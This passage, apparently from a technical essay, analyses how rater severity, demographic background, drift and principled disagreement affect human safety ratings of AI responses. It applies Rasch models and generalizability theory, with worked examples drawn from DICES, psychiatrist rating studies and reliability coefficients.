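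They first fitted one model to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and another to 7,333 annotations of comments targeting white people, and compared each annotator's severity between the two models. The median Black annotator was 0.35 logits stricter about comments targeting Black people than about comments targeting white people, which multiplies the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers by 1.42. The median white annotator was 0.03 logits more lenient about comments targeting Black people, which multiplies the odds by 0.97.

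Both figures could be off by the same amount, because fixing the criterion difficulties, as Sachdeva and colleagues did, does not guarantee that the two models share a zero point. Such an error would not change the difference between the two groups, which is 0.38 logits. That difference is modest compared with the 2.49 logits between the strictest and most lenient of five DICES raters.

The estimates for individual annotators are much less reliable, because the 4,276 annotators in the comparison judged an average of at most 1.7 comments targeting white people each.

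The second test used one model for both sets of comments, with a term for each combination of annotator and target group. Most of these terms were not significant. Among those with p-values below 0.10, white annotators were considerably more lenient than Black annotators about comments targeting Black people, and the reverse was true of comments targeting white people. About 850 of the 8,552 terms could pass that cutoff by chance, so the cutoff is a poor basis for singling out individual annotators. But chance alone would not tend to make each group stricter than the other about comments targeting its own members.

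For the third test, Sachdeva and colleagues matched annotators from eight racial groups with comments targeting the same eight groups, using 55,603 annotations. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were all significantly stricter about comments targeting their own group. Only the results for white (p = 0.0001) and Black annotators (p = 0.0007) would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. Latino annotators showed no significant effect despite a large sample. One sentence in the paper calls Black and white annotators "more lenient" about their own groups, but its results show the opposite.

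Raters' severity also depends on how they view the target group. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) used Rasch models to estimate how readily each annotator applied the hate speech label to posts mentioning different groups. Annotators applied it more readily when they considered the group competent (coefficient 0.07, standard error 0.013). A panel that considers a group less competent may therefore under-report abuse of it.

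### Do higher scores mean more serious violations?

Groups can also differ in how well their scores distinguish minor violations from serious ones. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* measures this without assuming that all raters share one scale. The crowd raters in its first dataset belonged to 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. They scored AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Five experts also labelled each image safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

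The researchers used the most common score in each group as its score for an image and calculated two measures, both running from 0 to 1:

- Weighted recall area is the chance that a group gives a randomly chosen unsafe image a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as failures.
- Monotonic precision area shows whether experts call more images unsafe at each step up in the group's score. If the unsafe share at scores 0 to 4 is 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the measure is 0.60. If it is 10%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 80%, the measure falls to 0.47, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same thing.

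The monotonic precision areas for the five ethnic groups were:

| Group | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latino | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The type of violation mattered more than the rater's group. Latino raters had the lowest value for sexual content, but they separated unsafe images from safe ones nearly as well as the others (a weighted recall area of 0.62, compared with 0.64 to 0.66). The researchers single out Latino and Black raters as the most responsive to bias, but the average combining both measures was 0.296 for Black raters and 0.294 for White raters, with a margin of error of about 0.01.

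The results also depended on the standard used for comparison. When the researchers replaced the experts' labels with the scores of the other crowd raters, the Black groups had the lowest values on both measures, which was not the case with the experts' labels. A low value can therefore mean that a group disagrees with the chosen standard rather than judges carelessly.

The measures also don't fully separate discernment from strictness. In the researchers' simulations, lowering some of a rater's scores reduced the weighted recall area considerably, even though the images stayed in largely the same order.

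### Strictness that changes over time

A rater's severity can drift over weeks of work. Analysts can model this with an interaction between rater and period, but they also need to know whether the responses changed. If every rater flags more responses in week 6 than in week 1, the raters may have become stricter, or the responses may have become more harmful.

Evaluators can check whether a rater's severity has drifted by mixing some of the first week's responses into later batches. Suppose a rater judges the same responses in weeks 1 and 6, flagging 12 only in week 1 and 30 only in week 6. The estimated change in severity is ln(30/12) = 0.92 logits, with a standard error of 0.34. A rater who remembers the earlier answers may repeat them, which would hide some of the drift.

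Estimating each rater's severity separately for every period takes a lot of data. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, reduces the amount needed by linking each period's severity to the previous one, since raters usually change gradually.

Fatigue may make raters less consistent rather than stricter. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* therefore lets a rater's ability to tell cases apart change smoothly over the rating sequence. It also lets each judgment depend on the previous case, since a rude reply may seem harmless after a bomb recipe. The researchers demonstrate the model on smell ratings, for which they knew the presentation order. Safety teams could use it only if they recorded the order in which each rater saw the responses, and they should randomize that order anyway.

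*Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) reports that its test detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when they were very large. Failing to find fatigue is therefore weak evidence that raters stayed alert.

There is little direct evidence about drift in safety or moderation work, and some apparent drift has other causes. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones for the third round. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Adding the newcomer would raise the panel's average from 27% to 40%, even if nobody had changed their standards.

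Ordinary inconsistency can also look like drift. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), five people labelled toxic texts, and the researchers checked whether each person gave similar texts similar labels. Average consistency was 86% to 91%, depending on the form. The figures are rough because so few people took part, but evaluators should expect some labels to change even when a rater's standards stay the same.

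Agreement between raters can rise sharply during training. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of annotators independently labelled the same posts, 100 a day for four days, and conversations were part of the process. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93%. Some of this was presumably learning, but partners may also have adopted each other's habits. Percentage agreement can also be high because hate speech is rare. Comparing raters from different pairs, or comparing raters with an outside expert, would have shown whether they had moved towards a common standard.

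### Choosing a remedy

Retraining makes sense when a written rule settles the question and a rater applies it wrongly. Eckes suggests retraining exam raters who are harsh on one criterion and lenient on another. But the rule may be unclear, so evaluators should first go through some of the disputed responses with the rater. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* recommends a similar check on a small set of reference examples when a group scores low on both measures, and suggests revising the instructions for crowd raters and experts.

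If a rater remains erratic on one topic after retraining, evaluators should give that topic to someone else, because no adjustment can correct for random flags. The rater can continue with other topics. Evaluators then need to check that the reassigned topic's remaining raters still rate enough of the same responses.

A topic-specific correction suits a rater who is consistently strict about a topic and has judged many responses on it. Evaluators should usually correct by less than the estimated interaction, because a large estimate is often partly chance. If interactions typically have a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, and one rater's estimate is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.6, the best guess at the true interaction is only about 0.3 logits. The dynamic model makes a similar reduction for particular cases by assuming that each rater's departures from their usual severity follow a normal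 distribution centred on zero.

When a rater's severity drifts over time, evaluators can estimate it separately for each period. They should also estimate it separately before and after retraining, so that they don't correct old ratings with the rater's new severity. New raters should judge reference responses before their ratings count.

When the differences are between demographic groups, it is better to report each group's results separately. In DICES-350, an all-Asian panel would have reported an unsafe rate of 39% and an all-White panel 29%. Correcting both to a common severity would hide that gap, and people disagree about whether it is an error. Publishing each group's rate and the panel's composition at least shows how much the result depends on who rated.

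Evaluators also have to decide who should judge content about a particular group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) favours raters who identify with the group a comment is about, because they give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters do. Sachdeva and colleagues worry that this would leave minority raters to judge abuse aimed at their own groups, and would rather train majority raters to recognize it. Reporting a mixed panel's results separately by group would show whether that training worked.

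## Whether disagreement about harm is error

Whether a strict rater is making a mistake depends on what evaluators want the ratings to measure. People use "true harmfulness" in at least four senses, and a flag can be wrong under one of them and right under another.

### Four things "true harmfulness" can mean

True harmfulness can mean the average judgment of a stated population, such as adults in the United States. Generalizability theory calls this kind of average a universe score. Strict and lenient people both belong in the average, so a strict rater's flags cause an error only if the panel contains too many strict people. Ratings can estimate the average if the raters are a representative sample of the population.

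True harmfulness can mean what experts judge to be harmful. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), hold that a mental-health safety benchmark is valid only if its results match the judgment of expert clinicians. On this view, most of the public can be wrong about whether a response is harmful. Ratings can establish whether it is if the raters are experts and largely agree.

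"True harmfulness" can mean the harm score in a fitted model, a latent variable that the analyst infers because nobody can observe it directly. Any connected set of ratings is enough to estimate this score, but what it measures depends on the panel and the criteria.

True harmfulness can also mean the harm that a response would cause in the world. Ratings alone cannot establish this, because raters don't see what happens to the person who reads the response.

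A psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari and colleagues gave an example that separates these meanings. A chatbot that tells a troubled user "you're doing fine" may feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. Most of the public might pass that reply, but it might fail a clinical standard because it doesn't suggest professional help. A Rasch model fitted to the public's ratings would give it a low harm score, but the actual harm would depend on whether the user put off seeing a doctor.

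| Meaning | What ratings can establish | Is a rater's extra strictness an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a population | The average, if the raters represent the population | No, unless the panel has too many strict raters |
| Expert standard | The verdict, if experts rate and largely agree | Yes, when the standard is more lenient |
| Latent variable | A score relative to the panel and criteria | The model subtracts it without judging it |
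| Harm in the world | A forecast | Nobody can tell without data on outcomes |

The psychiatrists doubted their own predictions. One said that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk, and another said that the same response might suit one patient and harm the next. They were rating single replies to invented users, whose age, history and support they had to imagine. Testing whether these ratings predict harm would require following real users and recording, for example, whether they sought help. Without that evidence, a harm score only summarizes opinions about likely harm, even if the statistical model fits the ratings well.

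### Strictness that a whole panel shares

The Rasch model measures each rater against the others, so it cannot detect strictness or leniency that they all share. High agreement can also hide strictness that two raters share, as in the German writing exam in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009). Raters 13 and 16 were the two strictest of the 18 raters, at 2.09 and 2.40 logits above the average. They still gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they both marked, and their weighted kappa of 0.67 was equal to the highest among 14 pairs.

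If the exam had employed only these two raters, the model would have set zero midway between them, with one 0.16 logits above it and the other 0.16 below. Every examinee's estimate would have been about 2.2 logits lower, and the raters' good agreement would have looked like evidence that the marks were sound. Niu and colleagues make the general point that agreement statistics can be high when raters share a bias.

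Evaluators can detect such a shared bias only with a standard from outside the panel, such as the experts' labels in DICES-350. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the raters' majority did not, and the reverse happened in another 4%. If we treat the two sets of labels as two raters, the experts were stricter by about ln(30/4) = 2.0 logits. This figure is rough because a majority vote does not behave quite like a single rater. Analyzing the 104 raters' own answers could not have revealed the gap, however many conversations they judged.

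Whether the 2-logit gap means the raters were too lenient depends on what the developer wants to measure. If it wants to apply its own policy, the experts are a reasonable anchor, and the raters missed many violations. If it wants to know what the public considers unsafe, the anchor should be a representative sample of the public, and the gap measures how far the experts are from public opinion. A team could then anchor its regular raters to reference responses that such a sample had judged. Anchoring to actual harm would require reference responses with known consequences, which are much harder to get.

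### The case for removing rater differences

Educational testing removes rater severity from scores because it is unfair for a candidate's result to depend on who marked the work, which the Council of Europe chapter calls the "luck of the draw". *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003) concludes that examiners will always need a procedure for adjusting the final score, because strong rater effects can persist despite training.

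This argument applies to AI models however "harmful" is defined. When the strict rater saw most of model A's responses and few of model B's, the schedule made A look nearly twice as harmful. Even someone who considers strict and lenient views equally legitimate has no reason to let a model's score depend on which rater was scheduled to see more of its responses.

Researchers in the testing tradition also make the stronger claim that differences between raters are irrelevant to what is being measured. An exam board can say this because it decides what counts as good German. A developer has similar authority over its own content policy, but much less over whether a joke about religion is harmful. If it asks raters whether a reply seems unsafe "for any reason", it invites them to use their own values.

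Even exam raters differ in more than strictness. In the chapter, Thomas Eckes reports that trained and experienced raters fell into types, with some giving most weight to vocabulary and syntax and others to correctness or fluency. He also warns that pushing raters to agree can make the marks less valid, because raters may settle for judging superficial features. Eckes (2020) found that raters who marked short listening answers as right or wrong differed less in severity than raters of writing or speaking usually do. Presumably a scoring guide that settles most cases leaves less room for personal standards.

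### The case for keeping them

Perspectivists argue that researchers should keep disagreement in the data. Jafari and colleagues trace the idea to Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's CrowdTruth framework, which holds that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity and that a single "correct" label discards information. Federico Cabitza and colleagues extended this in 2023 into a general case for preserving disagreement instead of reducing it to a consensus. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) cites Barbara Plank's 2022 work for the related point that communities and individuals have different values about what counts as harm.

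Showing raters more of the conversation may settle a disagreement caused by an ambiguous reply. It may not help if they disagree because they have different values, in which case the developer has to decide whose values to apply.

To study such disagreement, Li and colleagues chose 150 prompts (not responses), many of them borderline, and asked 100 people to rate each one from 0 (completely benign) to 100. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Raters who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, and more educated raters gave lower ones.

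Li and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is systematic and not simply noise. The trait results are weak evidence for this. With only 100 people, thirteen traits that had no real effect would still explain about 13% of the differences between people's average ratings by chance. If those differences made up a fifth of the total variance, the traits would explain 2.6% of the total by chance, slightly more than Li and colleagues found. Their model also has no term for the individual rater, so it treats one person's 150 ratings as 150 separate pieces of evidence about that person's traits.

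Li and colleagues' better evidence comes from personalization. AI safety models predicted ratings more accurately when adapted to individual people, so at least part of each person's departure from the average was stable. Some of the gain may come from people being consistently strict or lenient, which a Rasch model would also capture.

Estimating severity does not in itself erase raters' perspectives, because the model produces a severity for every rater, and these show how far raters differ. That information is lost when evaluators publish only the adjusted harm score, so a perspectivist has more reason to object to that kind of report than to the model. But the ordinary model does miss differences between raters that depend on the content.

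### What each agreement coefficient counts as error

An agreement coefficient that penalizes constant differences in severity can be low because some raters are stricter than others. A low value of such a coefficient does not by itself prove that raters hold conflicting views, though researchers often cite it as proof.

Suppose raters K and L score four responses on a five-point scale:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
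|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater K | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater L | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

L is always two points higher, so their correlation is 1 although they never give the same score.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in several versions. The consistency version ignores constant differences and equals 1 here. ICC(2,1), the version for a single rater drawn from a larger pool, is:

variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance)

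For K and L, these variances are 0.33, 2 and 0, so ICC(2,1) is 0.33/2.33 = 0.14. All of the shortfall comes from severity.

Krippendorff's alpha is even lower, at −0.40. It compares disagreement about the same response with disagreement between any two ratings in the data. K and L always differ by two points on the same response, so their squared difference is always 4. Two ratings picked at random have an average squared difference of only 2.86, partly because both may come from the same rater. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.86 = −0.40. Alpha can thus be negative even when two raters put every response in the same order.

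The consistency version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) is appropriate only when the same raters judge every response and only the order of the responses matters. Otherwise, differences in rater severity can change the result, and ICC(2,1) correctly counts them as error.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari and colleagues make one of the strongest cases that expert disagreement about AI safety is not error. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, then independently rated 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Their agreement, measured by ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor.

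Disagreement was largest on some of the most dangerous topics. Ratings differed from the mean of the three by an average of 0.602 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest. In the abstract, suicide and self-harm rank first, although hallucinations were marginally higher. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but it may be very small, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.26 points. Part of it could also come from the scale, because raters have little room to disagree when nearly every response deserves a 5.

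Jafari and colleagues then interviewed the psychiatrists and found three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A mainly asked whether a response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would stay engaged and seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. Psychiatrist C emphasized culture and context, and wanted chatbots to be explicit about their limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, that more calibration would not resolve it, and that averaging the ratings produces a compromise none of the three would endorse.

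Their best example is the criterion on boundaries and disclaimers, which had the lowest ICC (0.087) and an alpha of −0.203. They interpret the negative alpha as meaning that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. That is true of the raters' overall score levels, since A averaged 3.82 and C averaged 2.13, but it does not mean that the raters ranked the responses in opposite orders. The numerator of the ICC is the average covariance between pairs of raters, so a positive ICC means that, on average, pairs of raters tended slightly to give higher scores to the same responses.

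They also report that when A gave a 4 on this criterion, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, and to 89% of those to which A gave another score, so the 96% is little evidence of how C reacted to the responses that A liked.

### How much a severity correction could recover

All three psychiatrists rated every response, so differences in their severity do not affect how the responses rank by average score. The relevant measure is therefore the reliability of the ratings when constant differences between the psychiatrists are not counted as error.

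Jafari and colleagues do not report how much each psychiatrist's scores varied, but their other figures put a ceiling on the improvement. For boundaries, the average distance from the mean was about 0.77 points. Three whole-number ratings that far apart have an average variance of at least 1.057. The differences between the three psychiatrists' means account for 0.820 of this, which leaves at least 0.237 for everything else. The reported ICC then implies a variance of 0.101 between responses:

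- With severity counted as error: 0.101 / (0.101 + 0.820 + 0.237) = 0.087
- With severity removed: 0.101 / (0.101 + 0.237) = 0.30

If the remaining variance is larger than this minimum, the second figure falls. The same calculation for all eight criteria gives:

| Criterion | Largest gap between rater means | ICC(2,1) | Krippendorff's alpha | Highest possible value without severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
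| Boundaries and disclaimers | 1.69 | 0.087 | −0.203 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.82 | 0.161 | −0.014 | 0.25 |
| Seriousness of harm | 0.78 | 0.186 | −0.001 | 0.27 |
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.204 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| Empathy | 1.24 | 0.204 | −0.024 | 0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.73 | 0.256 | 0.062 | 0.40 |
| Actionability | 0.69 | 0.274 | 0.131 | 0.39 |
| Active listening | 0.40 | 0.295 | 0.209 | 0.33 |

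(The paper gives the gap for likelihood of harm as 0.45, but its own means of 3.96 and 4.78 differ by 0.82.)

Severity therefore explains most of the extreme result for boundaries, but not the low reliability in general. Removing it would raise the average reliability across the eight criteria from 0.21 to at most 0.33. On the two harm criteria, which matter most for a safety evaluation, at least 73% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's scores would still not come from differences between responses that the psychiatrists agree on.

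The sample of responses may explain some of the remaining problem. A's average was above 4 out of 5 on six of the eight criteria, so most of the responses were probably fairly good. Reliability is the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, so it falls when the responses are alike, even if the raters are just as careful. The same psychiatrists would probably have had higher coefficients if more of the responses had been plainly dangerous.

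### Which psychiatrist was strict about harm?

The argument that C had one coherent outlook depends on whether high scores on the two harm scales mean more harm or less, and Jafari and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They read C's high scores as more harm. C also gave the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy, so they infer that C found the responses both inadequate and dangerous.

Their rubric is scored in the opposite direction. On the seriousness scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. On the likelihood scale, a 1 means the user is more than 80% likely to act on harmful content, and a 5 means there is no harmful content or the response clearly discourages harmful action. The psychiatrists saw these descriptions while they rated. The overall averages also combine all eight criteria without reversing any, which makes sense only if 5 is the best score on every criterion.

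The interviews also support the rubric's direction, in which 5 means harmless. A averaged 4.3 on both harm criteria, which Jafari and colleagues explain by noting that responses without active harm generally passed. If a 5 meant severe harm, A would have considered the typical response very dangerous. The ratings released in SISL's *lohfmh-dataset* can be used to check this further. If 5 means harmless, responses that score high on correctness should usually score high on the harm criteria too.

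C was therefore almost certainly the most lenient of the three about harm, and B was the strictest. This removes the evidence that C was consistently severe. C may still have had a coherent outlook, since someone can believe that a reply is unlikely to hurt anyone and still ought to mention that it comes from an AI. But a single severity estimate would describe C badly. A Rasch model fitted to all eight criteria would rate C as moderately strict overall and therefore adjust C's harm ratings in the wrong direction.

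### A clash of values or an unclear rule?

The interviews do not show how much of the disagreement was principled. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The interviewers also set out to explain the statistical patterns, and people can usually find a reason for a rating they have already given. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the effects of the outlook cannot be separated from those of the person.

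The dispute about boundaries is the most convincing case of a real difference in standards. C gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot recommended professional help and did not present its reply as therapy. Both could explain their standards clearly, and C's ratings closely followed the standard C described.

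However, the rubric had no clear score for a common type of reply. A 2 is defined as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. C emphasized the missing disclaimer and A the recommendation, but two people with identical values could have disagreed in the same way.

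Bentley and colleagues settled this point in their rubric, which rates a reply "suboptimal but low potential for harm" if the chatbot fails to remind the user that it is an AI. They broke five broad criteria into 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave a valid crisis contact. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three rating each conversation, and reached an alpha of 0.77 across all criteria. The equivalent figure for Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists was 0.147.

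We can't credit the rubric with the whole improvement, because the two studies differ in many other ways. All six clinicians worked for the mental-health company Spring Health, as did the researchers, and the clinicians received feedback after every 30 conversations. Combining the criteria also raises alpha, because some faults were common and others rare. For example, clinicians found a dangerous failure to ask about suicidal thoughts in 53% of ratings on one criterion, but found that the chatbot had missed the risk altogether in under 2% of ratings on another. Clinicians who know which faults are common will agree fairly often, even if they don't agree about particular conversations.

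In 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Still, the result strongly suggests that experts can apply a common standard to suicide-related responses.

Jafari and colleagues object that settling such disputes would require an expert to abandon a clinical philosophy, but experts who are asked only to apply a rule don't have to endorse it. Judges can apply laws they would have voted against, and C could record a missing disclaimer under a rule that treats it as minor. Whoever wrote the rule has then made the value judgment. High agreement shows that the clinicians could follow Bentley and colleagues' rubric, not that the missing disclaimer is minor.

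### Naming a population and reporting the spread

Several intermediate proposals keep the statistical correction without treating every difference as a mistake. Jafari and colleagues recommend calculating reliability for each criterion and averaging scores only where it is adequate. Raters would state their outlook before they start, and the results would show ratings by outlook. Responses that divide the raters would go to a person for review or make the system act more cautiously.

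Asking psychiatrists for their outlooks in advance would also test the theory behind the proposal, which is that outlooks drive the ratings. If they do, psychiatrists who declare the same outlook should agree with one another more than with the rest. The test requires several psychiatrists per outlook, and each should rate some responses twice so that researchers can measure how much one person's ratings of the same response vary.

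A developer that wants a population's judgment should name the population, recruit or weight raters to match it, and publish the spread of views along with the average. The Rasch model can supply these figures. Suppose a response has a harm score of −1.39 on a criterion with a difficulty of 0, and severities in the population follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit. The report could give:

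- The chance that a person of average severity would flag the response: 20%
- The share of the whole population that would flag it: 24%
- The range of flagging probabilities for the middle 80% of people: 6% to 47%

Two responses can have the same average rating even if one divides people more sharply. The ordinary model would not capture this difference because it assumes that the spread in severity is the same for every response.

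Choosing the population is a decision about whose judgment counts. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and community health workers may judge a chatbot's replies differently from psychiatrists. For a crisis line, it may make sense to give more weight to people who know that setting. A general-purpose chatbot serves both people in crisis and people who are curious, so averaging ratings across all of them could hide the danger that people at risk see in a response most users find harmless.

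## How generalizability theory divides the variance in ratings

Once evaluators have decided whose judgment counts, they can still recruit only some of those people and test a model on only some of the prompts users might send. Generalizability theory measures the uncertainty this sampling causes. Unlike the Rasch model, it does not adjust anyone's score.

### What is measured, and under which conditions

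Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) uses an imaginary essay test to explain the theory more accessibly than Cronbach and colleagues' 1972 book. The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, which is what the scores are meant to tell apart. In Brennan's example it is the students, and in a safety evaluation it may be the AI models. Any other set of conditions that could affect a rating, such as the prompts or the raters, is a facet. A model's universe score is its average over all the prompts and raters that the analyst considers acceptable.

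If one analyst accepts any adult as a rater and another accepts only psychiatrists, the same model has two universe scores, and a reliability figure for one is weak evidence about the other.

A facet is random if its conditions are a sample from a larger set to which the results should apply. It is fixed if every repetition of the evaluation would use the same conditions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) uses both kinds for a Chinese exam. It treats the two types of task, telling a story and answering an email, as fixed because every version of the exam includes both, and it treats the particular tasks and raters as random. A safety evaluation could treat its hazard categories as fixed and the prompts within them as random.

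Fixing a facet raises the reliability because it limits the claim to the conditions studied. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, analyzed 419 pupils' texts that two raters had each scored on eight rating scales, such as vocabulary and spelling. For the same ratings, one reliability coefficient was 0.89 when the eight scales were treated as a sample of all the scales someone might use, and 0.95 when they were treated as the only scales of interest.

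### Estimating the variances

If every rater judges every model's response to every prompt, each rating is the overall average plus seven effects, one each for model, prompt, rater, the three pairs of these, and all three together. Analysts cannot separate the three-way effect from chance, so they combine the two in a residual. If the effects are independent, the variance of the ratings is the sum of seven variances, known as variance components. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates these components.

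The traditional method is analysis of variance. The analyst calculates a mean square for each effect, which measures how much the relevant averages differ. The mean squares are scaled so that they would all be roughly equal if the ratings were pure noise. A mean square also includes variation from other effects, which the analyst has to subtract.

In the writing data, the mean squares were 9.62 for pupils, 0.41 for pupil by rater, 0.47 for pupil by scale and 0.15 for the residual. Each pupil had 16 ratings, so:

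pupil variance = (9.62 − 0.41 − 0.47 + 0.15) / 16 = 0.56

The 0.15 is added back because both subtracted mean squares contain it. Real differences between pupils made up 51% of the total variance. Another 14% came from pupils doing better on some scales than on others, and 3% from the two raters disagreeing about particular pupils.

In *Generalizability Theory*, Verhelst (2004) warns that raters must work independently during a G study, because joint decisions make the results useless. The raters should also be a random sample of the people who will do the actual rating. A study that used only the most motivated raters would overstate the reliability of the later ratings.

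### Deriving G and Φ

The second step, a D study (for "decision"), uses the variance components to predict the reliability of untried designs. The main rule is that averaging over several conditions divides a component by the number of conditions.

Suppose all the models answer the same prompts and the same raters judge all the responses. A strict rater then raises every model's harm score equally, and so does a prompt that draws harmful answers from every model. These effects cancel when we compare two models. The effects that do not cancel make up the relative error variance:

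V(model × prompt) / prompts + V(model × rater) / raters + V(residual) / (prompts × raters)

Now imagine repeating the whole evaluation with new prompts and new raters. Only the models' universe scores carry over, so the covariance between the two sets of scores is V(model). The variance within each set is V(model) plus the relative error variance. The correlation between the two sets is therefore:

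G = V(model) / (V(model) + relative error variance)

When we judge one model against a fixed limit, there is no second model to cancel the effects of strict raters or difficult prompts. The absolute error variance therefore includes three more terms:

V(prompt) / prompts + V(rater) / raters + V(prompt × rater) / (prompts × raters)

The corresponding coefficient is:

Φ = V(model) / (V(model) + absolute error variance)

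As Verhelst shows, this is the correlation we would expect if every model had its own random prompts and raters in each round.

Take a five-point harm scale with a variance of 0.02 for models, 0.20 for model by prompt, 0.02 for model by rater and 0.50 for the residual. With 200 prompts and three raters, the relative error variance is:

0.20/200 + 0.02/3 + 0.50/600 = 0.0010 + 0.0067 + 0.0008 = 0.0085

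G is then 0.02 / 0.0285 = 0.70. Doubling the prompts or doubling the raters would each take 1,200 ratings per model instead of 600, but doubling the raters helps much more:

| Prompts | Raters | Relative error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 0.0085 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 3 | 0.0076 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 6 | 0.0048 | 0.81 |

The residual is by far the largest component, but it contributes only a tenth of the relative error because it averages out over 600 ratings. The model-by-rater variance is a twenty-fifth the size but contributes nearly four-fifths of the error, because it averages out over only three raters. With three raters, no number of prompts could raise G above 0.75.

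To calculate Φ, we also need the variance between raters, which measures how much they differ in severity. Suppose this variance is 0.06 and the prompt and prompt-by-rater variances are zero. The absolute error variance is then 0.0085 + 0.06/3 = 0.0285, so Φ is 0.02 / 0.0485 = 0.41.

The standard error of measurement is the square root of the error variance. It is 0.09 points for comparing models and 0.17 points for judging one against a limit. The models' universe scores have a standard deviation of only 0.14 points, so this evaluation ranks the models moderately well but is a poor guide to whether any of them meets the limit. (How reliable a particular pass or fail is also depends on how far the model is from the limit.)

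Severity cancels only if the models share their raters. If each model had its own three raters, G would fall to 0.41 as well.

Treating the three raters as fixed raises G to (0.02 + 0.0067) / 0.0285 = 0.94, because their opinions of particular models then count as part of the universe score. That figure is correct for describing only what these three people think, but it would be misleading in a report about what people in general consider harmful.

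### Labelling responses and comparing models

Many safety teams use the same ratings both to compare models and to label individual responses, for example to train an automatic classifier. The two uses need different calculations because the object of measurement changes from the model to the response:

| Component | Variance | When comparing models | When labelling responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.02 | Signal | Signal |
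| Model × prompt | 0.20 | Error, averaged over prompts | Signal |
| Model × rater | 0.02 | Error, averaged over raters | Error, averaged over raters |
| Residual | 0.50 | Error, averaged over prompts and raters | Error, averaged over raters |

When a model is unusually harmful on one prompt, that adds noise to a comparison of models, but a label should record it. The signal for labelling is therefore 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. With three raters, the error variance is 0.52/3 = 0.17 and the reliability is 0.56. Six raters would raise the reliability to 0.72. Adding prompts would not change it, because ratings of other responses don't measure the harmfulness of the response being labelled.

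Jafari and colleagues calculated reliability for labelling individual responses and found a value of 0.27 for a single psychiatrist. The reliability of the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings ranged from 0.22 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.56 for active listening. These figures do not measure how well the ratings could rank the four chatbots, because a ranking averages many responses from each one.

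A ranking is less reliable when the models are similar, just as labels are less reliable when the responses are similar. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a study of AI models' behaviour, found a G below 0.80 on only one dimension, safety calibration, where it was 0.60. The study attributes this to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, not to low agreement between raters. If the models' scores in our example were half as spread out, G would fall from 0.70 to 0.37, but the standard error would still be 0.09 points. Evaluators should therefore report the standard error alongside G.

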